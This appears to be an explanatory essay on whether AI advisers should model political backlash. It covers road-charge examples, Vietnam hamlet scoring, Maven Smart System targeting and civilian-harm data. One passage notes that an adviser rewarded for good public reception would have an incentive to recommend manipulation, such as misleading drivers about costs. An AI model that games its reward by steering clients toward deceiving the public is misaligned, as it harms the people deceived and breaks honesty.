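# Whether AI advisers should model the political backlash to the actions they recommend

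## What does it mean for an AI adviser to model political backlash?

An AI adviser recommends or ranks actions for a person or organisation to decide on. Armies, governments and companies use such systems for decisions that affect other people, such as which target to strike or whom to house first. An adviser that models political backlash also estimates how those people will react politically and whether their reaction will undo the decision.

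According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, military AI advisers draw on satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals to present analyses, recommendations and predictions to decision makers. Civilian governments use AI mostly for tasks other than advice. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey of mostly rich countries, found that 31 of 36 members used AI in internal processes and only 13 used it to support policymaking. Germany and the United States did not take part.

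The client is the person or organisation that receives the advice. The affected public are the people the recommended action affects, and they are usually not the client. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split in the software that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use to sort cases. Officials can act on a recommendation, while the people whose cases they sort can only respond, appeal or contest it, and usually far outnumber the officials. Backlash is roughly what happens when many of these people respond at once and outside the appeals procedure.

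Clients vary widely in how much they decide for themselves. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for picking the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and largely ignored its suggestions. The ICRC worries about the opposite case, in which an officer under pressure approves whatever the machine recommends and becomes a "human rubber stamp". Both tools are advisers in the sense used here, but a bad forecast from the officer's tool would do much more damage.

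### What counts as backlash

Political backlash is a hostile collective reaction to an action that works against the action's aim. It can take the form of protest, electoral punishment, repeal, refusal to cooperate or violence. People can disagree with an action without working against its aim, as when a driver thinks a road charge is unfair but pays it. But if enough drivers refuse to pay, or elect a council that has promised to scrap the charge, the city loses what it wanted from the charge.

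Political scientists tend to define backlash more narrowly. In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Alter and Zürn say that a backlash movement must have a retrograde objective (a return to some earlier social condition), pursue extraordinary goals and tactics that challenge the accepted scripts of politics, and have entered mainstream public discourse. An opposition party that campaigns in the usual way for a lower fuel tax would not meet the second condition, however angry its voters. Their closing article, *Theorising backlash politics* (2020), treats backlash as a distinct sub-category of contentious politics, the wider category of public struggles over collective claims.

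Speyer, in *Backlash*, objects that the definition hardly separates backlash from concepts scholars already had, particularly norm contestation (disputes over whether a shared rule is valid or how it applies). Speyer would reserve the word for resistance by members of a group to the group's own institutions and their fundamental norms. Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy backlash*, reviewed the literature on climate policy and found that the concept was fragmented and used inconsistently, but still advised against defining it too narrowly. In their view, backlash can be ordinary and extraordinary politics at the same time, and it can have good as well as bad effects on policy.

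The narrow definitions leave out too much for an adviser's purposes. Suppose villagers stop passing information to a foreign army after a raid. The army has lost its informants, but the villagers have no programme for restoring the past and may never appear in a newspaper. Speyer's version would seem to exclude them too, since they do not belong to the army's side. *Reactions to policy action* (Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a client needs to know, treating backlash as an abrupt negative reaction that threatens a policy's adoption and durability.

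A drawback of the broad definition is that it groups justified protests with vicious ones. Whether an adviser should give them the same weight is a moral question that the definition does not settle.

### Three ways to build the adviser

Suppose a city wants to charge drivers for entering its centre, and can either launch the full charge at once or phase it in with rebates. The benefit, measured in arbitrary units, includes everything the city hopes to gain. The phased version has a smaller benefit because the rebates weaken the charge, but it angers fewer people. For simplicity, assume that repeal eliminates the whole benefit.

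| Option | Benefit if the charge survives | Chance of repeal | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 100 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Phase in with rebates | 80 | 0.1 | 72 |

An adviser that ignores political reactions compares options only by their direct effects, meaning what each achieves before anyone reacts. If launching at once has a direct effect of 100 and the alternative has one of 80, the adviser recommends launching at once.

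An adviser that forecasts reactions and reports them gives the council the same two benefit figures and each option's chance of repeal. Multiplying each benefit by the chance that the charge survives gives 60 for the launch (100 × 0.6) and 72 for the phase-in (80 × 0.9), which reverses the ranking. Either the council or the adviser can do this multiplication. In both cases, councillors can see and dispute the 0.4 chance that the launch ends in repeal. The council can still launch at once, either because it thinks it can win the argument or because it would rather lose with the full charge than succeed with a weaker one.

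The remaining design picks the action that the system predicts people will receive best. With only two options, it also picks the phase-in, which has the lower chance of repeal. But a third option could be a token charge on a single bridge, with a benefit of 20 and a 0.02 chance of repeal. Its expected benefit is 19.6, by far the lowest of the three, but people will resent it least, so an adviser that optimises for reception recommends it. Doing nothing might score even better on predicted reception.

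*Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* (Logg-Scarvell, 2025) describes how pressure from elites and the grassroots shut down both countries' carbon pricing schemes after only a few years. An adviser that ignored the risk of repeal and compared carbon prices only by the emissions they would cut would have overrated them.

Most of the dispute is about whether an adviser should go beyond reporting a forecast of backlash and optimise for reception. It is hard to object in principle to a council learning that its plan may not survive the next election. The objections to reporting are mainly practical, since the forecast may be wrong or may not be worth producing. Optimising for reception can lead to bad advice even when every forecast is right, as in the bridge toll example.

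People can make the same mistake without any software. In Utrecht University's *From pushback to progress*, Logg-Scarvell observes that policymakers increasingly see the need to account for backlash, and that this can produce "overly cautious policies that hinder ambitious climate action". A council that becomes too cautious in this way can at least notice and argue about it, but if the software's ranking already favours options unlikely to provoke backlash, the council may never see the bolder ones.

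An adviser that optimises for reception, instead of only reporting the forecast, also decides for the client how to respond to it. Liu and colleagues describe how American courts use predictions that a defendant will miss a court date. Judges consult them when deciding whether to jail someone before trial, and courts also use them to assign supervised release, which means electronic monitoring in one place and counsellors and social services in another. The prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one of these responses. The city could likewise respond to a 0.4 chance of repeal with rebates, a slower timetable or a referendum, or it could press on and accept the risk.

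A city can improve the reception of a charge without changing the charge, for instance by misleading drivers about what they will pay. Rewarding an AI adviser for good reception therefore gives it an incentive to recommend manipulation.

Liu and colleagues argue, as a rough test, that a prediction is enough by itself if the institution knows enough to put a value on the outcomes of its alternative decisions. The invented city passes because it has those values, 100 and 80, and lacks only the chances of repeal. Real councils seldom have such precise figures, which may be part of the appeal of a system that simply names the best option.

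### How accurate the forecast has to be

The reversal in the road-charge example depends on the estimated 0.4 chance of repeal after an immediate launch. If the true chance is *p*, launching immediately is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds the phase-in's 72 whenever *p* is below 0.28. The two options tie at 0.28, and each percentage point above or below that widens the gap between them by one unit.

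So if the true chance is 0.4, following the forecast gains the city 12 units. If it is really 0.2, launching at once would have been worth 80 units, and a council that followed the forecast loses 8 of them. In that case, an adviser that ignored reactions would have served it better. The forecast helps only if it is accurate enough to place the true chance on the correct side of 0.28. Correcting it from 0.4 to 0.35 would make it more accurate but wouldn't change the council's decision, because both figures are above 0.28.

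Bias in the estimate of *p* does more harm than uncertainty about it. If the council thinks 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely, the average is still 0.4 and phasing in is still the better choice. But suppose an adviser habitually estimates a 0.4 chance of repeal for launches that in fact end in repeal one time in four. Every city that follows its advice will phase in a charge worth 72 when it could have had 75. No single city will discover the error, because one surviving charge is consistent with either number. Reliably telling 0.4 from 0.25 takes a record of several dozen comparable launches, which a city would struggle to find.

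The other inputs matter too. If the chance of repeal for the phased charge is 0.25 instead of 0.1, its expected benefit falls to 60 and the options tie again. A scheme that runs for a few years before repeal, as the Australian and Canadian ones did, also does some good in that time. If a repealed charge still delivers half its benefit, then with the original forecasts of repeal, launching at once is worth 80 and phasing in 76, which restores the original ranking.

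This assumes that 0.4 and 0.1 are the chances of repeal that each choice would itself cause. Past records do not give these chances directly, because the cities that launched at once may already have differed from the others.

### Why counterinsurgency is the usual test case

Researchers have studied reactions of this kind most closely in counterinsurgency, a government's or foreign force's campaign against an armed rebellion that lives among civilians. One reason is that when a raid or an air strike turns a district against the force that carried it out, the force may lose informants and soldiers, and the other side may gain recruits. According to Trebbi (2019), in *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, the United States was spending billions of dollars a year on countering improvised bombs alone, and the insurgents adapted, effectively offsetting this with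 investments of tens of millions. In Afghanistan the share of such bombs that caused damage or casualties stayed at around 23 percent from 2006 to 2014.

Soldiers also record attacks in detail, and nobody has a comparable record for road charges. Trebbi traces the surge in quantitative work on insurgency to new statistical methods and to the release of detailed incident data, above all the American military's logs. The Afghan log holds more than 600,000 reports from 2008 to 2014, covering direct attacks, indirect attacks and bombs, each with a location, a time and a short description. The Iraqi log covers more than 250,000 events between January 2004 and July 2007. A researcher can therefore compare a district in the weeks after a strike with a similar district that had no strike, and repeat the comparison many times.

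Afghan villagers were never the client of any system that advised a foreign army, and they could not vote its commanders out. An adviser that cared only about its client's success would still have a reason to predict how the villagers would react, because their reaction could make the client lose the war. Counterinsurgency is therefore a fairly clean test of whether forecasting reactions helps the client, regardless of whether the adviser cares about the public. In a city, the client's success and concern for the public are harder to separate, because the drivers who resent the charge also elect the council.

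The records have gaps. Databases that researchers compile from news reports, which Trebbi also discusses, capture spectacular attacks more reliably than small ones. Incident logs show where and when an attack happened, but not why. A bomb that goes off the week after an air strike may be revenge for it, or may have been planted before the strike. Much of the research on civilian harm deals with the statistical problem of telling these cases apart.

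## What goes wrong when advice ignores political reactions?

An adviser can be right about everything it considers and still make its client worse off if it ignores how people will respond. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, criticized economists' advice to governments on these grounds. An economist typically looks for a market failure, such as a monopoly or pollution that costs the polluter nothing, and recommends removing it. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the balance of political power may depend on that same market failure. Removing it can give power to people who will use that power badly, and the later damage can exceed the immediate gain.

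### The missing term

Their model has two periods. A government chooses a policy *x*₁ now, and politics will determine another policy, *x*₂, later. *W*₁ and *W*₂ stand for social welfare in the two periods. If today's choice had no effect on later politics, an adviser would simply pick the *x*₁ that makes *W*₁ as large as possible. At that point a small change in policy makes almost no difference to welfare, which in symbols is *W*₁′(*x*₁) = 0. (The prime mark means the rate at which something changes.)

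Acemoglu and Robinson then let today's policy change who holds power. They write *p*₂ for the distribution of political power in the second period. The function π gives the distribution that today's policy leads to, so *p*₂ = π(*x*₁). The function ξ gives the later policy that this distribution leads to, so *x*₂ = ξ(*p*₂). The best policy today now has to satisfy a longer equation:

*W*₁′(*x*₁) + *W*₂′(*x*₂) × ξ′(*p*₂) × π′(*x*₁) = 0

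In the added term, read from right to left, π′ is how much today's policy shifts power, ξ′ is how much a shift in power changes later policy, and *W*₂′ is how much that change in policy affects welfare. An adviser who ignores politics leaves out the whole product. This does no harm if today's policy doesn't change the distribution of power (π′ = 0) or if power doesn't influence later policy (ξ′ = 0). Otherwise the advice misses the best policy, and following it can be worse than doing nothing.

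In this invented example, a higher *x* means a policy that favours groups who are already powerful. Suppose the ideal policy is 10 in both periods, and welfare is 100 minus the square of the distance from 10. Later policy always ends up 4 points above today's, because powerful groups use their gains to push for more.

| Policy today | Welfare today | Later policy | Later welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
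| 7 (no reform) | 91 | 11 | 99 | 190 |
| 10 (best for today) | 100 | 14 | 84 | 184 |
| 8 (best overall) | 96 | 12 | 96 | 192 |

An economist who recommends moving from 7 to 10 is right that welfare today will rise by 9, but later welfare will fall by 15, so the country would do better to stay at 7. Moving only to 8 would be better than either.

Economists already knew that fixing one distortion can make another worse. Acemoglu and Robinson also suggest expecting trouble from reforms that enrich already dominant groups, weaken the groups that hold them in check, or take away whatever a government uses to keep its supporters loyal. They describe their examples as mainly illustrative, and their model cannot be used to determine the sizes of π′ and ξ′ in any real country.

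### Unions and a devaluation

Their leading example is the trade union. A union pushes its members' wages above what they would otherwise earn, and many economists would advise limiting its power to do so. But higher wages are one of the main reasons people join, so membership falls when the union can no longer deliver them. Unions also fund parties and organise workers politically. In Brazil, Lula helped organise strikes that began over pay, and the Workers' Party that grew out of them helped force the military from power. When unions shrink, large employers face less opposition, and later policy may move in their favour. If it moves far enough, the country loses more than it gained from correcting wages.

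Researchers have since tested part of this chain using American right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers in unionised workplaces decline to pay union fees. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) found that after such laws passed, turnout was 2 percentage points lower in the affected counties, fewer working-class candidates served in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative. This is fairly good evidence that π′ and ξ′ are not zero here, but whether welfare fell depends on what one thinks of conservative policy. Crooked Timber's *Economists and the theory of politics* (2013) took the lesson of Acemoglu and Robinson's essay to be that unions were often well worth their economic cost, though Acemoglu and Robinson themselves wrote that limiting a union's monopoly is certainly right in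 some circumstances.

In the union case, the harm comes from a group that has become too weak to react. This isn't backlash in the sense used here, because it requires no riot or repeal, so an adviser that looked only for public anger would miss it.

Ghana in 1971 is a more typical case of backlash. Kofi Busia, who became prime minister in 1969, inherited an overvalued currency and price controls. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Ghanaian governments kept these policies because they provided resources and cheap food to city dwellers, whose support governments needed, at farmers' expense. The policies also made shortages of foreign currency unavoidable. On 27 December 1971, under pressure from abroad, Busia signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund that included a 44 percent devaluation. Riots and demonstrations followed. About two weeks later, the army overthrew Busia's elected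 government and then reversed the devaluation.

This account is a little too simple. The CIA's *Ghana A Very Different Junta* (1972), a secret report from three months after the coup, judged that its leaders acted mainly from personal grievances, including anger over promotions and assignments. They acted amid growing unrest over the economy, but Busia's austerity measures had begun in mid-1971, well before the devaluation, and included cuts to the army's budget and benefits. The devaluation may have brought down a weakened government that could otherwise have survived, or the officers may have been about to act anyway. If they were, the political reaction that the IMF's advice left out was smaller than this account suggests.

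A later Ghanaian government, under Hilla Limann, expected a coup if it devalued the currency, according to an unnamed embassy official in the Multinational Monitor (1982). Refusing the IMF's terms was also risky, so Limann needed a forecast for each option, not just a warning about devaluation.

### A security score for every hamlet

The Vietnam War provides much stronger evidence, because a computer had a small influence on where the bombs fell. The United States was trying to build a South Vietnamese state that could survive a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong, without American troops. Dell and Querubin (2017) estimated how bombing near villages affected that effort in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*.

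American advisers began grading the security of South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village, in 1967. At first they gave letter grades by impression. When two studies showed that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground, the United States hired a consulting firm to build something more objective. Officials now answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a score:

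1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group it began by treating five security classes, from very insecure to very secure, as equally likely.
2. It revised those probabilities with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. This required tables of how likely each answer would be in a hamlet of each class.
3. It averaged the result into a number between 1 (very insecure) and 5 (very secure) and rounded it. A 4.4999 became a 4, and a 4.5001 became a 5.
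4. It combined the 19 rounded numbers, two or three at a time, into one whole-number score for the hamlet.

Military planners saw only the final score, which was based on tables that were partly guesswork. For one group of questions, the designers asked field officers to estimate the probabilities, got widely varying replies, threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

The score rated how secure a hamlet was but included no estimate of what bombing would do there. It did not automatically trigger strikes. Air force planners weighed it alongside the goals for the military region, the safety and position of friendly troops, and enemy movements. But more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and corps commanders planned most attacks in advance under a quota, which left plenty of room for the score to change a decision.

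### How rounding separates cause from effect

Comparing bombed hamlets with unbombed ones would prove little, since planners may have bombed places where the insurgency was already growing. The rounding gives a fairer comparison, because two hamlets on either side of a threshold could have almost identical answers, yet planners saw them rated a full class apart. Over the next quarter, the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in hamlets just above one. The average share was 28 percent.

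Bombing and Viet Cong activity had been similar in the two groups of hamlets before the computer produced the score. Officials could hardly have pushed a hamlet's score across the cutoff, because nobody saw the unrounded numbers.

Dell and Querubin also had a natural placebo test. In a 1969 pilot of the system, the computer calculated scores but nobody passed them to planners. If hamlets just below a threshold had some hidden feature that attracted bombs, they should have drawn more bombing after the 1969 scores too, but the extra bombing appeared only once planners could read the scores.

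The score did not affect the use of ground troops, naval attacks or development teams in the following quarter. So if hamlets just below the line later fared worse, the bombing is the likely reason.

Dell and Querubin then divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in bombing to estimate the effect of a given amount of bombing. The table shows their estimates of how a hamlet changed when it went from no strikes to the sample average of strikes in 26 percent of months until the American withdrawal.

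| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
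| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

Bombing strengthened the insurgents both as fighters and as a political organisation, and weakened the government it was meant to protect. The guerrilla squads were made up of local part-time fighters, so their growth cannot be explained just by units moving in from elsewhere. Where bombing affected nearby villages, it tended to help the Viet Cong there too, rather than frightening villagers into turning against them.

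The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. Falling below a threshold raised long-run bombing by only 4.4 points, so the figures in the table are the observed differences scaled up about sixfold, which assumes that each additional strike does as much harm as the last. The 95 percent confidence interval for guerrilla squads runs from roughly 5 to 49 points. About four-fifths of the observations come from thresholds between the three most secure classes, so the results mainly describe places the government already held fairly well.

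Grievance is the most likely reason that bombing pushed people into the insurgency. Insurgents were hard to tell from civilians, and half the bombs from a common American bomber landed more than 447 feet from their target. In wartime interviews with prisoners and defectors, people who had volunteered for the Viet Cong reported grievances against the government more often than people the Viet Cong had conscripted. Bombing could also have driven people to join by ruining their livelihoods, but its measured economic effects were weaker and slower.

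### The loop

After a strike, security worsened, and officials recorded this in their answers for the next quarter. The computer then gave the hamlet a lower score, which made another strike more likely. A hamlet that had narrowly missed a threshold could therefore face years of additional bombing.

The score could be accurate at each step, since the hamlet really had become less secure. But planners could not tell from it whether a hamlet had become dangerous on its own or because they had bombed it, and the two cases call for opposite responses. Data that could have distinguished the two cases was stored in the same computer, and Dell and Querubin took many of their outcomes from the scoring system's tapes.

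Separate military records and opinion surveys support the same finding as the questionnaires, in which officials may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down Viet Cong activity. A more serious limit is that the study covers only strikes that depended on the score. Planners with detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever the score, and those strikes may have had different effects. Research on other wars has produced mixed results.

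American leaders did think about how villagers would react. McGeorge Bundy, a political scientist who became national security adviser, told President Johnson that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by making its consequences worse for those who waged it. Walt Rostow, an economist who succeeded Bundy, thought a ruthless show of strength would convince peasants that the government was "the wave of the future". Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, expected heavy bombing to drive people into cities, out of the insurgents' reach. Dell and Querubin found more insurgent activity, less engagement with the state, and no sign of migration on the scale Huntington predicted.

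So the score left out the reaction, the missing term in Acemoglu and Robinson's equation, while the men at the top counted it as a benefit when it was a cost. Adding a forecast of reactions to the scoring system would have helped only if the forecast had come from the evidence in the hamlets. If the designers had taken it from Bundy, the computer would have recommended even more bombing.

### The army's region and the marines'

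In their second comparison, Dell and Querubin examine whether a different way of fighting would have provoked less resistance. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the army commanded the region next to it. The army relied on firepower and on raids to find and destroy the enemy. The marines placed small units in villages to work with local forces, built schools and provided medical care. According to their 1962 manual, firepower alone would fail because it did not remove the original cause of the resistance.

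The study compares about 300 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. Before the marines arrived, Viet Cong attacks were about equally common on both sides. Under the marines' command, hamlets on their side were much less likely to be attacked or to have armed insurgents present, and they had better schooling and health care. The Viet Cong's political organisation was about as common there as on the other side, so the marines seem to have reduced the violence without removing the movement behind it.

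Surveys from a wider strip, up to 100 kilometres from the boundary, suggest that attitudes also differed. People in the marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans, and 39 points more likely to report no hostility towards the United States in their community. Some respondents may have told interviewers what they thought the authorities wanted to hear.

This evidence is weaker than the bombing study because it comes from a single boundary, and the two services differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts. Dell and Querubin cautiously describe the result as hearts and minds "won—or lost less", and add that it cannot show whether the marines' approach was better than staying out of the war. Still, it suggests that the reaction depends heavily on the method, which an adviser needs to know when comparing methods for a client that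 has already decided to fight.

### Is politics the client's business?

Many advisers would say that predicting political reactions is not their job. They think an engineer or economist should state the technical merits of each option and leave the politics to elected clients, who know their voters better and have to answer to them. They might add that an adviser who predicts unrest may present political opinions as expertise.

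Advice that leaves out the political reaction still makes assumptions about it. Anyone who ranks the immediate road charge above the phased one because 100 is more than 80 has in effect assumed there is no chance of repeal. The ranking also holds if repeal is equally likely for both options, since that reduces both benefits in the same proportion, but assuming equal likelihood is also a political forecast, and a rather bold one.

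Acemoglu and Robinson list three reasons that economists give for leaving politics aside, each of which is itself a claim about politics. Some economists assume that politicians already want what is good for society, because it gets them re-elected. Others treat politics as random interference, which would be a good reason to ignore it if it affected every option equally. A third group holds that good economics is good politics. For example, supporters of Russian privatisation in the 1990s argued that it would take politics out of business by removing firms from politicians' control. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, privatisation instead enriched a few oligarchs, and the resulting backlash helped bring Vladimir Putin's authoritarian government to power.

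The objection is more convincing as a proposal for dividing the work. A transport model can estimate what a road charge would achieve, and the council can estimate the chance of repeal from its own knowledge of the city. This works well if the adviser makes clear that its figures leave out political reactions, and if the council has the time and knowledge to add them.

In Vietnam, those conditions gradually weakened. Until 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before they could allocate a sortie. As the air war grew, the military shortened the procedure to process more sorties. South Vietnamese officials were supposed to approve strikes on villages suspected of helping the Viet Cong, which might have added some local political judgement. In practice, they often gave the Americans blanket permission for a whole region. Leaving politics to elected Americans also did not help the villagers,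 who could not vote for them.

The worry that an adviser will slip its own opinions into the analysis is sound, but it applies to only part of the missing term. Whether a new law will weaken unions (π′) and whether weaker unions will change later policy (ξ′) are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer. Whether the country is worse off under the new policy (*W*₂′) is partly a question of values. An adviser can estimate π′ and ξ′ and leave *W*₂′ to the client.

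## Do today's advisory systems consider political reactions?

The hamlet score used in Vietnam gave planners no estimate of how villagers would react to bombing. The American military now has software that ranks ways to strike a target, and analysts who estimate how many civilians a strike will kill or injure. No public document describes a step for estimating how the survivors and their neighbours will respond politically. Much of the process is secret, so such a step may exist. But the officials who promote the software in public talk mostly about its speed.

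### What Maven recommends

The software is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, an officer uses it roughly as follows:

1. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one map. The American command for the Middle East was already feeding it 179 sources in 2024.
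2. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
3. The officer selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In public demonstrations, officers compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The officer orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

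Maven is therefore an AI adviser. At the third step, political reactions may not matter much, because villagers will hardly care which of two similar aircraft dropped the bomb. Reactions matter more to whether to strike at all, and Maven seems to have influenced that decision too. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the military used Maven together with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to suggest coordinates and rank targets. The ranking criteria are not public.

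Today's systems already have some of what a wider assessment would need. CSIS notes that Maven's map includes civilian populations, and that language models can help Maven's users interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An officer could presumably ask one of these models how a town would react to a strike. But the officers who most need the answer may be the least likely to think of asking.

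### Counting targets

In a letter dated 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that Palantir's Maven would become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The change was due by the end of September, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Feinberg wanted "AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy". Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

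By then Maven was in heavy use. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Pentagon officials said at a September conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

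*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the war began. Even President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections. This backlash came from the client's own voters rather than from the people being bombed.

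Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks the systems are not used to assess whether more strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have confused more strikes with victory.

This criticism is slightly unfair to the software. Nobody has suggested that Maven advised the president to go to war, and an estimate attached to a single missile launcher could not have predicted a midterm election. But the number of targets struck is easy to report and looks like progress. In July the admiral running the campaign reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, which suggested that the campaign was almost complete, although the war was not close to over.

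Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference that the department was good at tactical uses of AI but had underestimated how long wars would last. His proposed remedy was better data on supply chains.

### What a collateral damage estimate counts

American commanders must consider a collateral damage estimate when they judge whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes the five-day course in which analysts learn the method. They study the no-strike list, which protects places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, and then five levels of analysis. In the first four levels, analysts use tables of how far each weapon's effects reach to look for a weapon and a way of using it that would spare nearby civilians. In the fifth,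 they estimate casualties.

The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an earlier edition of the rules behind the course, lists the inputs to that last estimate, including a table of population densities and a casualty factor for each type of weapon. For some large buildings, analysts also work out what percentage of the building the strike will affect. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a strike affects half of a building that holds 20 people at night, and the casualty factor is 0.4. The estimate is 20 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4 casualties.

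The calculation doesn't depend on who the people inside are. The answer would be the same if they belonged to a clan that supplied most of the army's informants, even though their deaths could then harm the army much more than four deaths elsewhere. The syllabus has no lesson on how people respond to a strike.

The 2015 rules do mention political consequences as a reason for care. The Joint Staff cited the "potential strategic risk" to the American government when it told the armed services to train their analysts well. The rules also refer to a separate process for approving sensitive targets, in which senior officials probably make political judgements. But neither document gives them a method comparable to the tables for blast and casualties. The current edition dates from July 2024.

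The casualty estimate feeds into a legal test called proportionality. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* describes the test as whether the military advantage of a strike outweighs the expected loss of civilian life and property. A commander who thinks a strike will bring the enemy new recruits could count that as reducing the strike's military advantage, but the Air Force's wording doesn't prompt anyone to do so.

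A casualty estimate might still be a reasonable substitute for a forecast of backlash. If anger rose in step with casualties, a commander who kept casualties low would also keep anger low, and a separate forecast would add little. A separate forecast would be more useful if people's reactions depended heavily on who died or whom they blamed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Hudson cites Iranian figures from 155 to more than 175. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible.

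Targeting officials appear to have relied on outdated intelligence that did not clearly distinguish the school from the military compound next to it. The school had a public website and was visible in satellite images. Some news reports have also blamed over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played. As of late November, it had not released its findings.

A forecast of backlash would probably not have saved the school. If the data label a building as part of a military compound, the forecast will describe the reaction to a strike on a military compound, and the casualty estimate will be wrong for the same reason. The danger is easier to see across a whole campaign. If planners misidentify one target in a thousand, 13,000 strikes will include about 13 such mistakes. Nobody can know in advance which strikes those will be, but a government can still consider how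 people will react to them before deciding how many targets to hit and how quickly.

Speed also affects whether human judgement can account for political reactions that the software leaves out. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hudson, like the ICRC, doubts that approval given in seconds amounts to independent judgement. An officer who knows a district well might foresee a reaction that the software misses, but would need time to think about it.

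### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of military AI argue that it can make strikes more precise. If so, it might reduce backlash by killing fewer civilians, even without forecasting that backlash. Shabibi (2026) examined this claim in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. A summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

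| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 may also be due to chance. The first period had so few strikes that a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

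A larger problem is that the rules for strikes in Somalia changed at about the time Maven arrived. Shortly beforehand, President Trump had declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any new software. Maven may also have contributed, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster, but we can't tell from the totals how much each cause mattered.

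To measure Maven's effect on harm, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concedes that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role, and says only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but there is also no good evidence that Maven increased harm.

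The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that American actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed 5 deaths. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that Airwars' broad criteria may lead it to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Such mistakes would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one period than in the other.

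Maven was also a much simpler tool in 2017. It detected objects in video, and the military has since added weapon ranking and language models. Shabibi compares deaths and does not measure whether more Somalis joined al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, which an adviser would need to know to forecast backlash.

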